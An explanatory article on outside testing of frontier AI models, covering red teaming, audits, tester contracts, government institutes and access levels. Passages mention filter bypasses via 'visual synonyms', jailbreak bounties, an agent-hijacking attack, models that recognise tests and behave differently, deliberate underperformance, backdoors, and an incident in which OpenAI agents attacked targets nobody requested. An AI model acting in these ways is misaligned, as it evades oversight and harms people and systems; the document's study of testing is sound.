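# Outside Testing of AI Models: Contracts, Disclosure and Accountability

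## What outside testing of AI models is

Outside testing of AI models means that people who do not work for an AI company examine its models or its safety work. The testers include university researchers, specialist nonprofits, security firms, government institutes and individual experts in fields such as biology or law. They mostly examine the large general-purpose models behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, usually shortly before release. They look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and for ways around the safeguards meant to keep users from accessing those abilities. The company then usually reports some of the results in a system card, a document describing a new model's tests, risks and safeguards.

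*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) mentions two benefits of outside testing for companies: expertise from outside the company, in regional politics or medicine for example, and the trust that comes from involving independent experts in the assessment. Outsiders have a further reason to want testing, because a company that tests its own model is also trying to sell it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule.

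But it is hard for a tester to be both independent and well informed. Someone with no ties to the company can speak freely but sees only what every customer sees. To see more, that person needs the company's permission, which comes with conditions. Most arguments about outside testing are about those conditions.

### Kinds of test

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail, in order to find weaknesses. The name comes from military war games, which in the United States set "blue teams" against an enemy "red team". Computer security specialists adopted it for staged break-ins, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) explains in a 2025 article on AI testing. According to Ahmad and colleagues, red teamers found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can hold a spoken conversation, would sometimes unintentionally imitate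 the user's own voice when it answered. A finding like that proves that a weakness exists. A red team that finds nothing has shown only that those testers found no weakness in that version in the time they had, but CSET warns that people often read "we red-teamed the model" as an assurance of safety.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, especially what could cause serious harm. In MakeMeSay, a test that OpenAI published and described in a 2023 announcement, one AI system tries to get another to say a secret word, and the tester counts how often it succeeds. This measures persuasion and doesn't require any safeguard to fail. Many people also call this work "red teaming", and the confusion matters because capability evaluations and red teaming can mislead in different ways. A low score on a capability evaluation may mean that the model is weak or that the tester did too little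 to draw out its best performance.

Safeguard testing uses red teaming for a narrower purpose, to check whether a particular defence works. Outsiders attacking OpenAI's image generator DALL-E got past its filters against sexually explicit images by using "visual synonyms", innocent descriptions of things that look like the forbidden picture. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI strengthened the filters before it deployed the system. CSET suggests that such exercises should always include a version of the model without safeguards, so that testers can see how much the safeguards add.

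In a methodology review, the outsider examines the company's reasoning and evidence instead of attacking the model. One example is *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. The section covers the dangers of AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement was about how Anthropic interpreted its own evidence, so attacking the model alone could not have produced it.

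"Audit" has the strictest meaning of these words. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that others can trust that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. They divide audits into verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or analyses a system or the organisation that runs it. Suppose a company states that it monitors every AI agent working on its internal systems. An auditor would ask for a list of those systems and the monitoring logs, and would look for an agent that the monitors had missed.

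Brundage and colleagues count METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, but they also write that auditing in their full sense did not exist as of December 2025. A thorough methodology review is hard to distinguish from a modest audit. Lawmakers have still given audits an important role. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how to report evaluations, notes that AI governance frameworks increasingly rely on audits, but most give little guidance on rigorous reporting.

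### In-house, second-party and third-party testers

In some testing, a company's own staff attack and measure the model. Staff can start early and work on material that the company will not show to outsiders for legal or commercial reasons. The most useful thing to know about outside testers is whether they have a contract with the company. Second-party testers have one, while third-party testers, in the strict sense, work without one and use the public product under the terms that every customer accepts.

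AI companies do not use these terms strictly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) uses "third-party" for evaluators that the company gives deep access. It lists METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture among those it works with, all of which are second parties in the strict sense.

One defence of the looser usage is that financial auditors also work under contract with the companies whose books they check, and nobody takes the contract alone as proof of bias. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" in this way and judge independence by other criteria, such as disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditor and company. The more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations who signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) do the same. They ask, among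 other things, that no evaluator accept payment that depends on its findings.

Those conditions are sensible, but nobody can tell from the label "third party" whether a given tester meets them. A customer who reads that "third parties" tested a model does not know whether the testers could have published a bad result. Bogen, in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, describes a chart that places each audit by its scope and independence, which distinguishes a narrow test by an independent outsider from a broad test by a close partner. Even without a chart, "contracted" and "uncontracted" are clearer terms than "third party".

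Government institutes do not fit the scheme well. They resemble contractors because they test under agreements that a company may decline, but they answer to a government and do not depend on the company's fees.

### From the choice of a tester to an outside check

A contracted test usually runs through eight steps, and the company decides most of them.

| Step | What happens | Who normally decides |
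|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tester | Someone picks the people or the organisation | The company |
| Contract | The two sides settle scope, secrecy and any pay | The company proposes; the tester negotiates or declines |
| Access | The tester receives a version of the model and sometimes internal documents | The company |
| Test | The tester attacks, measures or reviews | The tester, within the company's scope and deadline |
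| Private report | The tester sends the findings to the company | The tester decides the content, the company often the format |
| Company response | The company fixes the problem, delays or restricts the model, or changes nothing | The company |
| Publication | The company writes its system card, and the tester may publish a separate account | The company, except where the contract leaves the tester free |
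| Outside check | Other people try to confirm what the company and the tester have published | Nobody in particular, unless a law gives a regulator the task |

According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's staff choose the members of the red team, the version of the model, the interface and the instructions before testing begins. The staff also make the first decisions about which dangers to test for, because they have seen the early results. The outside testers then expand or refine the list.

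The choice of version alone can change the test results. Companies often give testers a snapshot, a copy of the model saved during development. A snapshot without safeguards lets testers see the model's underlying abilities, but the findings will no longer describe the product if the company goes on to improve the model. A late snapshot with safeguards is closer to the product but leaves the company less time to fix any problems the testers find.

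OpenAI is not unusual in this. Brundage and colleagues found that companies that grant access to non-public information typically do so under individually written contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that these companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Most testers got no special access and, like any user, could only send the model questions and read the replies.

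A developer can have some control over what an outside tester publishes without having a veto. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. This is about as candid as a restricted publication can be, but the outside check is still weaker because readers cannot weigh the hidden evidence that supports the conclusions.

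Nobody selects uncontracted testers, and they have only the access that the public product allows. When they find a flaw, they look for someone to report it to, and publish it if they are willing to take the risk. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many researchers did not know which reporting channels existed or which one suited their case.

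### Three questions about accountability

Companies and their critics both say that outside testing makes AI developers accountable. Whether it does depends on who must explain what they did, to whom, and what happens to them if the explanation is bad.

Suppose an expert under contract finds that a model gives usable instructions for making a toxin. The expert must explain the finding to the company and may not be invited back after careless work. The company makes most of the decisions but has fewer people to answer to. It can judge the finding minor and release the model, and unless a law or a promise binds it, it doesn't have to explain that decision to the expert or the public. If somebody finds out later, the most likely consequence is embarrassment.

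These questions have firmer answers in financial auditing. Private auditors do the work, but public authorities set the rules and can act against auditors who break them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar division of labour for AI. The third question applies to testers as well as companies, since a tester who wrongly reassures the public can do harm.

Some companies explain themselves at great length without being forced to, but they can still control what the explanation includes. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive on the company's model cards and risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

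### How the practice developed

OpenAI first brought in outside red teamers for a major release in 2022, with the image generator DALL-E 2. Later that year it did the same for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The testers included the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. The centre received several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and it could not fine-tune them (train them further for a particular task). OpenAI disclosed this in the system card, adding that the released version had improvements relevant to some of the limits testers had seen in the earlier ones. The centre worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect the release. By the three questions above, the testing counts more as help for OpenAI than as a check on it.

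The practice became more formal in 2023. In July, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House that covered testing by independent experts before release. In September, OpenAI invited applications for its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of specialists from which it would choose testers for each project. Some would give as little as five hours a year. The company presented the network as a complement to third-party audits. That autumn, President Biden issued an executive order that defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ..." and told NIST, the federal standards agency, to write guidelines.

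Governments began to test models themselves in 2024. That August, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. A British institute, now the AI Security Institute, did similar work. Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. This is some of the better evidence that outside testing changes products. Participation remained voluntary, and only a few companies were taking part at the end of 2025.

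The timing of outside tests has come to look like a weakness, because companies use their models internally long before they sell them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the British research organisation GovAI, argues that the risks depend on this internal use, while outside tests have mostly gone through external interfaces before deployment. In a recent incident that supported the argument, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says the behaviour arose much earlier in development than the final version, so a test of that version could not have caught it. Apollo, which tests models for deception, hoped to do embedded work itself and so had an interest in the conclusion.

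On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay that called for slower AI development. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the essay also promised outsiders a lasting place inside Anthropic. In this arrangement, called embedded evaluation, outsiders work within the company with nearly the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day. Within the week, Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft had also called for embedded evaluators.

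Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to give a METR team such access. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) soon reported complaints from safety researchers that the programme fell far short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that their access did not match the pledge.

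## How testers are hired and what their contracts say

METR's position inside Anthropic is unusual. Most outsiders who test a model for its developer are individual experts on short projects, staff at specialist evaluation or security firms, crowd workers supplied by a vendor, or officials at government institutes. Their bargaining power varies widely. A well-known evaluator can negotiate because the developer benefits from naming it in a system card, while a crowd worker may not know which company the work is for. OpenAI has published a guide to its red teaming and excerpts from its contracts, so its practice is the easiest to examine.

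### Individual experts

When OpenAI invited applications to its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it looked for people who had expertise in fields such as chemistry, law and child safety, spoke more than one language, and had no conflicts of interest. It didn't require experience with AI. Membership doesn't guarantee work. OpenAI pays members for the time they spend on a project, and they work under a non-disclosure agreement. They can publish their other research, but the company warned that project work might stay confidential indefinitely.

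Some experts judge a model without trying to break its safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls this subject-matter expert probing. Before the release of GPT-5, a panel of experts worked through biological scenarios they had devised, using a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, even a harmful one. They then scored how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. The experts report through structured surveys, which make their answers easy to compare but can miss concerns the company did not think to ask about.

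A company can also pay testers for success instead of time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first "universal jailbreak", a single prompt that gets the model to answer all five of the programme's biological safety questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI invited biology red teamers it already trusted, and it vetted new applicants. It may choose to give a smaller award to anyone who comes second. The non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages, so the winner cannot publish the winning prompt without permission. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had set the same secrecy terms in August 2025. That programme had ten questions and offered a second prize of $10,000 for a team that needed several prompts.

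### How OpenAI designs a red-teaming campaign

Ahmad and colleagues break a campaign, meaning a red-teaming effort with a defined scope, into four steps:

1. Choose the testers to suit the goals and the priority areas.
2. Decide which version of the model they will use.
3. Prepare the interface, the instructions and a format for recording findings.
4. Combine the findings and build repeatable tests from them.

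Choosing testers starts with asking of each possible danger, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously and seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading pictures and biased depictions of people. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a campaign for its o1 reasoning models that covered the models' skill at AI research and requests for help in planning real-world attacks.

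The instructions describe what the model can do, which safeguards it has and which risks matter most. Testers may try whatever they like in exploratory work, but in structured work the company can specify the subject, the imagined attacker and the format of the results. The interface also affects how they test. An API lets testers run large batches of prompts, the consumer product shows what a customer would see, and a feedback tool can display several answers side by side. Testers usually record the prompt, the answer, the type of problem, and a risk rating with their reasons for it.

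In the last step, OpenAI's staff decide whether each example breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one. They can then reuse the testers' prompts. For DALL-E 3, they had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like the red team's. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that writes the image requests had refused the forbidden prompts or rewritten them adequately. An expert's afternoon of work can thus become part of a test that the company runs for years. The experts have no chance in any of the four steps to check what the company concluded from their work.

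For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and visited three public events. They found much the same sequence across most red teaming of generative AI, and they object to its narrow scope. Most AI red teamers only send prompts to a finished system, whereas military and security red teams often examine the organisation behind it. Members of the public who join public red-teaming events can point out faults but have no say in what the company builds.

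### Specialist evaluators and security firms

Specialist organisations get a looser brief. OpenAI says they use their own methods and reach their own conclusions about a particular ability. For GPT-5, they examined hacking, the planning of laboratory work, long autonomous tasks, and scheming and deception. METR used its time-horizon evaluation, which estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. SecureBio contributed a test of practical virology knowledge. These organisations can publish full reports as well as appear in the system card, provided OpenAI approves the text, as the security firm Irregular did with its GPT-5 assessment.

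OpenAI sometimes asks specialists to review its tests instead of running their own. Before it released gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download and modify, it trained copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate the worst a malicious user could do. Because few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with assessors, who sent back recommendations. It published which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others, which is not part of the four-step campaign.

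Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They had accepted the general commitment in September, without dates. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### Government institutes

A government institute gains access through a voluntary agreement with the developer, often a memorandum of understanding, which records what the two parties intend to do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute signed agreements of this kind with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Under them, it planned to send the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In May 2026 the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and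 Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit new directives from the commerce secretary. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, the agreements supported work in classified settings, and experts from other agencies could take part. One stated purpose was to drive "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides what to fix.

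The full text of one British agreement is public. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), signed by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, promises the UK's AI Security Institute "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's most advanced models. The memorandum lasts 36 months and is not legally binding. It does not specify which models the institute will get, when access must begin or who may publish results. If Google DeepMind handed over a model two days before launch, the institute could object but could not enforce anything. The memorandum also covers unrelated business, including a possible "Gemini for Government" offer to British departments. A separate research memorandum, announced in the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, provides for joint publications.

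Testers and developers have worked closely even under loose terms. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) recounts how AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, as an ongoing project not tied to a single launch. The two teams met about once a week. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and attacked again as OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining them with an attack that hijacks the agent, its team could break in on about half of its attempts. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is the company's own account, but it is specific, and it suggests that goodwill and technical skill can achieve a lot without a binding contract.

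The public learns much less from these tests than the company does. The British institute, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and would publish only some results. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute has no regulatory power and shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. It had still not released the text on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

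Government testers also answer to politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had made a Commerce Department AI centre, apparently CAISI's successor, report informally to one of its offices. The headline noted concerns about the centre's independence.

### The published contract excerpts

OpenAI attached three contract excerpts to its November 2025 article and called them "illustrative". They apparently come from more than one agreement, since two use "Supplier" for the tester, while the third refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party" and uses different defined terms. It is safest to treat them as two sets of terms, the supplier clauses and the researcher clause, and not to assume that any one tester signed both.

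The supplier clauses define confidential information broadly. It includes whatever the tester learns about OpenAI's business, products or technology through the work, as well as the "Supplier Work Product" and the terms of the agreement itself. OpenAI did not publish the definition of work product, but the wording "created or discovered by Supplier" suggests that it includes a tester's findings. The tester must keep all this secret and may use it only to perform the services. These obligations do not cover information that becomes public through no fault of the tester, that the tester can show they already had, or that someone else had the right to pass on. The supplier excerpts set no end date for the obligations.

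Companies have an obvious reason to protect secrets they share with a tester, but these clauses also make any flaw the tester discovers confidential. The contract's terms are secret too, so if OpenAI refuses a tester permission to publish, the tester may be unable to show anyone the clause OpenAI relied on.

A separate supplier clause on publication lets the tester use the work product for research, teaching and academic papers if the use is noncommercial, reveals no confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission, and has OpenAI's written approval before any publication or disclosure. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit it to those grounds. The company may never withhold approval for other reasons, but the tester has to rely on its good faith. A later section covers how these reviews have gone in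 practice.

The publication clause also makes the outputs of "Non-Public Models" confidential, along with any work product that came from using them. The definition includes "versions and snapshots" that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the proposed publication date. This cutoff helps the tester if OpenAI releases the model between testing and publication. But OpenAI may never release the particular snapshot that the tester used, so its outputs could stay confidential indefinitely.

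The researcher clause is less restrictive. Its most important exception to the duty of confidentiality is a time limit. The duty ends two years after the information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. A noncommercial research publication may also include results from OpenAI's generally available version without the company's approval, but results from any other version need written approval. The recipient may also make disclosures that a law or court order requires, but must first make diligent efforts to limit the disclosure and have the information treated as confidential, and must let OpenAI take part in the proceeding.

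### A flaw found three weeks before release

Suppose a tester finds a prompt that makes a snapshot give usable instructions for producing a toxin, and reports it to OpenAI. Three weeks later the company releases a version with different safeguards, and its system card does not mention the flaw.

| Situation | Supplier clauses | Researcher clause |
|---|---|---|
| Release day | The tester needs written approval to describe the flaw | The tester needs approval to describe the snapshot, but may publish noncommercial research on the released version |
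| One year later | No change | No change |
| Two years after the disclosure | No change; the excerpts set no end date | The tester may describe the flaw in the snapshot, unless the information is a trade secret |
| A regulator asks | The excerpts contain no exception for legal demands | The tester may answer if a law or court order requires it, under the conditions above |

The tester would naturally try the prompt on the released product next. If the flaw is still there, the researcher clause lets the tester publish the new result, but not the fact that OpenAI had known about the problem for three weeks, because that comes from the snapshot. If the prompt no longer works, the tester can report only a failed attack. Readers will not learn that a serious flaw existed, and OpenAI gets no public credit for fixing it.

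Even the retest is risky under the supplier clauses, because the prompt is probably work product, which the tester may use only to perform the services. An ordinary customer who found the same prompt could try it on the public product and publish the result without asking OpenAI. A contract can therefore leave a tester less free than a customer to discuss a flaw, even when the tester knows the most about it.

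If OpenAI describes the flaw in its system card, the published information is no longer confidential and the tester may repeat it. But if the card calls the flaw minor and the tester has unpublished evidence that it was severe, the tester still needs approval to publish that evidence.

It is unclear when the two-year limit would end. The limit runs from the disclosure of the information, not from the model's release, but OpenAI disclosed only the snapshot, and the tester discovered the flaw. A court might start the clock when the tester received access, in which case the limit would expire about three weeks before the second anniversary of the release. It might instead start the clock when the tester found the flaw, or hold that OpenAI never "disclosed" the flaw at all. The excerpt also doesn't settle who decides whether something is a trade secret, and a company could argue that details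 of how to defeat its safeguards still qualify. Even on the reading most favorable to the tester, the finding would come too late for most of the model's users, though it would be useful as history.

The researcher clause helps a tester who receives a court order, but it is unclear whether an informal request from a government office also counts as a legal requirement. None of the excerpts protects a tester who warns a regulator without being asked. Whistleblower laws may protect that tester regardless of the contract, depending on the country and on whether the tester counts as an employee.

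The excerpts also leave gaps that would matter on release day. They set no deadline for OpenAI's review and leave unclear whether silence counts as approval, whether the tester may announce that OpenAI refused permission, and whether the tester may warn another developer whose model has the same flaw. They also don't give the tester a right to correct OpenAI's summary of the work. The full contracts may cover some of these points, and a large evaluator may have negotiated better terms.

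### Pay and working conditions

OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, in money or in credits for its models, and promises that payment never depends on the results. Some organisations decline payment on principle. An organisation with grants or other clients can turn down money or a bad contract more easily than a freelance expert can.

Red teamers have to think like attackers and look at harmful material, which Ahmad and colleagues warn can lower their productivity or cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups. They recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. They also note that early access to new models can amount to hidden compensation, because it may give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. Public credit is harder to get. If a non-disclosure agreement never expires, testers may be unable to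 show their best findings to a journal or a future employer.

Crowd workers are usually in the weakest position. AI companies hire them in large numbers through vendors. Most reporting covers workers who write and grade training examples, not those who attack models, so it is indirect evidence about red teamers, although the hiring system is similar. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article about people who train AI systems, follows an unemployed writer called Katya, who asked for a pseudonym because she feared retaliation. An AI interviewer screened her for Mercor, a vendor whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. She signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer.

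Katya then joined several hundred people who wrote sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers to them and detailed criteria for judging an answer. Other workers reviewed the results. Her managers called the company only "the client" and never told her whose model she was training or what the project was for. She liked the work and thought the pay was good. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled. Mercor scheduled the induction for her next project on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed.

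Someone in Katya's position can hardly negotiate a right to publish, because she does not know whose permission she needs. Other workers have faced worse conditions. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported on outsourced staff whose work helped make ChatGPT less toxic. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists low wages, unpaid training and a lack of mental health protection among US data workers' complaints. Workers are also still exposed to disturbing material. The A.V. Club's *Microsoft contracts humans to review Copilot’s creepiest images* described contractors who, in 2026, had to judge which sexualised picture best matched a user's request.

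### The Sora leak

In November 2024 a group of artists publicly protested such terms. OpenAI had given them early access to Sora, its unreleased video generator, and on November 26 they shared that access with everyone through Hugging Face, as Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*.

In an open letter to "corporate AI overlords", artists testing Sora said OpenAI had recruited them as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". They now believed that it wanted them for "art washing", to persuade the world that Sora was good for artists. They complained that hundreds of people were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion, while a competition would reward only a few by screening their films. They also objected that OpenAI's team had to approve every output before an artist could share it. Boucher (2024)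 discussed the letter in *Reply to Dear Corporate AI Overlords Letter*.

OpenAI closed the access within hours. By then users had made 217 videos, according to Elwes (2024), an account from the artists' side. The leakers knew they were giving up their own access and any part in OpenAI's future programmes.

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix replied that the artists had helped shape the tool and its safeguards. Felix added that taking part was optional and that the artists did not have to use Sora or give feedback, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers*. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) adds that OpenAI asked the artists only to use Sora responsibly and not to share confidential details during development. The company also noted that it had given the artists free access, and it promised further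 support through grants and events.

The two sides disagreed less about the facts than about what kind of arrangement this was. OpenAI's answer is a good one if Sora was a free preview, because nobody had to use Sora, but if the artists were red teamers, OpenAI had promised to pay for such work when it set up its Red Teaming Network a year earlier. The approval rule might be reasonable for a preview, where a company wants to control which clips from an unfinished product reach the public, but it also prevents a tester from showing the public a fault. OpenAI's 2025 promise of compensation applies to "third party assessors", and the article containing it does not mention artists or creative partners.

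## What testers may see and how long they have

A tester's contract usually also limits what the tester can examine, and so what they can conclude. Suppose a tester asks a model a hundred times for help making a nerve agent, and it refuses every time. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and a safeguard that worked on those hundred prompts. Testing a version of the model without the safeguard might settle the question, but another hundred refusals won't.

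### What each kind of access can show

Most testers have "black-box" access, meaning they can only send questions and read the replies, as any user can. They can find weaknesses this way but can't rule them out. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible prompts. Black-box tests have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

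Some models can tell when someone is testing them. Apollo Research calls this evaluation awareness and warns that a deceptive model could look harmless in a test and behave differently after release. Good behaviour under ordinary questioning is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model can recognise a test.

A "helpful-only" model is trained not to refuse requests, so testers don't have to wonder whether it failed because it refused. If it gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent, it has the ability, though that is little evidence of how the released product would behave. If it fails, a determined attacker might still get more out of it with better prompts or further training.

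Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers often see only a summary. Testers who can read the original reasoning, called the raw chain of thought, can sometimes tell whether a model was unable to do a task or was deliberately underperforming. METR had this access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that the companies use themselves. But harmless-looking reasoning doesn't prove that a model has no hidden aim, because the text may leave out something that affected the answer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists among its open questions whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to undermine its developers' controls.

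Testers who fine-tune a model on data they choose can bring out abilities that prompts alone did not, which gives a better estimate of the worst that someone could do with the model. This estimate matters most when customers can fine-tune or download the model themselves. Results from the fine-tuned model are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer will see.

Companies can also show testers some of the model's internal numbers. If testers can see the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, they don't have to ask the same question hundreds of times and count the successes. Deeper access includes activations, the values the model computes as it works. Apollo Research argues that this access gives stronger assurance, because testers can check whether a model behaves well for the right reasons. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried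 full access of this kind on a closed commercial model.

Internal documents and interviews let testers check a company's reasoning as well as its model. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risks, it received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Background information can also change how testers interpret a result. GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, note that the drawing is less impressive if the training data contained many similar ones.

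Testers can't tell from a company's documents what the company left out. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance is useful, but the tester has to trust that it is true.

Embedded evaluators can watch how a company works, which a test of a finished model cannot reveal. Apollo Research's examples are whether the company's monitors cover every use of a model and how the company responds to concerning behaviour. An evaluator who stays long enough can tell whether the company followed its procedures during that period, but can conclude much less about teams and training runs that were off limits.

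### A scale for comparing access

Companies and testers have no standard way to describe these differences, so "deep access" can mean very different things. Charnock and colleagues propose classifying access by how closely testers can examine the model, how much information they get about it, and how much time they have. The information covers the training data, how the company deploys the model, the results of its own tests, and its safety measures. They combine these three dimensions into three levels of access.

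| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, with helpful-only versions, snapshots from training and raw reasoning; testers can switch safety filters off | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the safety filters' responses | Adds full access to activations, training signals and safety filters, and the freedom to change the training objective |
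| Information | The model's standing instructions, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Adds the methods behind internal tests and the settings of the deployed product | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and the datasets used for safety training |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
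| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in ability | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the results |
| Standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row refers to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it in detail. The Code recognises three standards a company could use to meet this requirement: what providers already accept as good practice, the leading edge of research and technology, and techniques that go beyond it. Charnock and colleagues matched their levels to these standards. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that using "best practice" doesn't guarantee compliance.

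Level 1 counts as the minimum, but companies had not always met it. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, far short of 20 business days. The label "best practice" therefore fits what the Code appears to require better than what companies had been doing.

Charnock and colleagues think that companies could already offer Level 2. Companies have at times allowed fine-tuning and shown word probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters work. These examples show that each kind of access is possible, but not that any one tester has had all of them together.

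Giving testers more time, information or access to the model only partly makes up for limits on the others. Seeing the model's word probabilities can save testers time, but a thousand pages of internal documents are of little use to a team with a week to test the model. Even a complete description of the training data may not help testers find a backdoor if they can only send prompts.

### How much time testers get

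In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. A government evaluator had already described what fits into such short periods. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, sets out three tiers of testing:

- Light tests are mostly automated. They take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
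- Standard tests add manual work, such as new attack strategies and some expert red teaming, and take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests include full expert red teaming and sometimes studies of how much the model helps people with a task. They can take several weeks.

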